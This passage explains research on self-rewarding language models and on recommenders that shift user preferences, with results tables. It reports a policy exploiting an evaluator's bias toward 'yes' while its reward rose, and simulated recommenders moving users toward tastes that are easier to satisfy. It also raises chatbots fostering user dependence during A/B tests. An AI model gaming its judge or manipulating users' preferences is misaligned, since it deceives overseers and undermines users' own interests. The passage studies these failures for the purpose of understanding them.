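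These results may not transfer directly to large chatbots. All the users were simulated, and Kongsilp wrote the rules for how the shop's users reacted. The true-outcome runs also differed in more than the judge, because only the other runs gave the shopping model a second try at failed tasks and trained it to prefer successful retries. A larger model might judge itself better, and a dataset with millions of reactions would not depend so heavily on one mistaken farewell. But more data would not fix the errors caused by the hidden database, because more customers would thank the model for failures they could not see.

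### Models that reward themselves

Self-judging had looked more promising in earlier work with a much larger model. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B score its own answers and trained it on the resulting preferences. Over three rounds, the model got better at both following instructions and judging answers. It outperformed GPT-4 0613 and several other leading models of the time on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark.

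Later work suggests that such gains can be short-lived. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) tested a self-judging version of Llama-3-8B. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from about 22% in the second round to between 17% and 20% in the third, depending on whether the score was adjusted for response length. The paper suggests that using the same prompts in every round may have contributed.

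Researchers disagree about whether the judge should change during training. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes Meta-Rewarding, which trains the model's judging as well as its answers. It does this because a judge that stops improving gives less useful feedback and becomes easier to exploit. But when the same model answers and judges, training on bad judgements can make it a worse judge.

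Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to give safe answers, using GPT-5's judgements as the standard of quality. They reversed some of the model's own judgements to control how often these agreed with GPT-5's at the start.

| Initial agreement with GPT-5 | Change in answer quality after three rounds |
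|---|---|
| 84.8% (no judgements reversed) | +2.3 points |
| 80.6% | +0.3 points |
| 72.1% | −13.3 points |
| 17.0% | −78.3 points |

They then repeated the test with a frozen judge. At 72.1% agreement, the first round of training did little damage whether or not the judge was frozen. Over the next two rounds, quality fell by another 12.8 points when the judge changed with the policy, but by only 0.1 points when it stayed frozen. The bad labels themselves did little harm here compared with the deterioration of the judge. At 17.0% agreement, quality fell over the same two rounds by another 48.8 points with the changing judge and 6.0 points with the frozen one.

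How much agreement a model needs depends on the model and the task. Llama-3.2-3B started at 71.8% agreement, and its answer quality fell from 88.6% to 45.4% over three rounds with no judgements reversed. Three larger or newer models improved or held steady under the same conditions. This may partly explain why self-judging worked for Yuan and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter model but not for Kongsilp's much smaller ones.

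A small number of known answers can also stop self-judging from going wrong. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model's reward depended on how an evaluator answered questions about its solutions. Accuracy on reasoning problems rose at first, then dropped sharply while the reward kept increasing. The policy seems to have exploited the evaluator's tendency to answer yes. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. This is easy to do for mathematics, but most conversations have no known correct answer.

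The theory is more favourable, though it addresses a narrower question. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) proves that repeated rounds can succeed with a poor starting model when a single round would fail. In the early rounds, the model becomes more consistent by rewarding outputs in which it is already confident. This helps if its confident answers tend to be right, but it can't correct confident errors, because the early rounds don't compare its outputs with any outside preference.

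### When the users change too

Repeated updating can also change the people whose reactions provide the reward. FPO relies on correct labels to lower the scores of overrated outputs, but its steering term by itself only favours outputs that will lead to higher scores after the next refit. If a policy can make users easier to please, an objective that accounts for the policy's future influence rewards it for doing so.

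Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied this possibility with a simulated news recommender. The developer wants it to predict clicks more accurately, which it can do by learning what users like, or by changing their interests and driving away those who are hard to predict. In the simulation, showing users an article raised their interest in its topic, and users came back less often if they disliked what they saw.

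One experiment compared ordinary training with *population-based training*, which runs many copies of a model side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. Both methods used the same measure of success, but ordinary training optimised only immediate accuracy, while population-based training could favour copies that had made their users more predictable over several steps.

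A/B tests that decide which chatbot to release could have a similar effect. If a version makes users more dependent on it during the test, it may get more return visits and be chosen, even if nobody trained it to plan ahead. Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving the copies between separate groups of simulated users, so that no copy benefited from the changes it had caused. This worked in two very simple tests but not in the news recommender.

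In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared a recommender that maximised immediate engagement with one that maximised long-term engagement. They evaluated the items users chose against three sets of preferences, which only a simulation could provide together: the users' current preferences, their original ones, and those they would have developed with randomly selected content.

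| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by original preferences | Value by preferences under random content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender scored best on users' current preferences because it had moved users towards tastes that were easier to satisfy. Judged by their original preferences, what they chose had slightly negative value. The penalty reduced engagement somewhat but kept the recommendations valuable by all three standards. It also worked when Carroll and colleagues trained the recommender on a model of users learned from past choices, although that model relied on an assumption about how people choose.

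The researchers designed the simulated users so that shifting their preferences would be rewarded. These figures therefore don't show how often real products shift users' preferences. Some changes in taste are also harmless, since people may come to like something because they understand it better. Showing users random content only roughly approximates how their preferences would develop without a recommender.

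If a system changed what its users like, new preference labels from the same users would not reveal the change, because they would sincerely prefer what the system had led them to like. To detect it, a developer would need a record of what the users wanted earlier, or a comparable group that had used a different version of the system.
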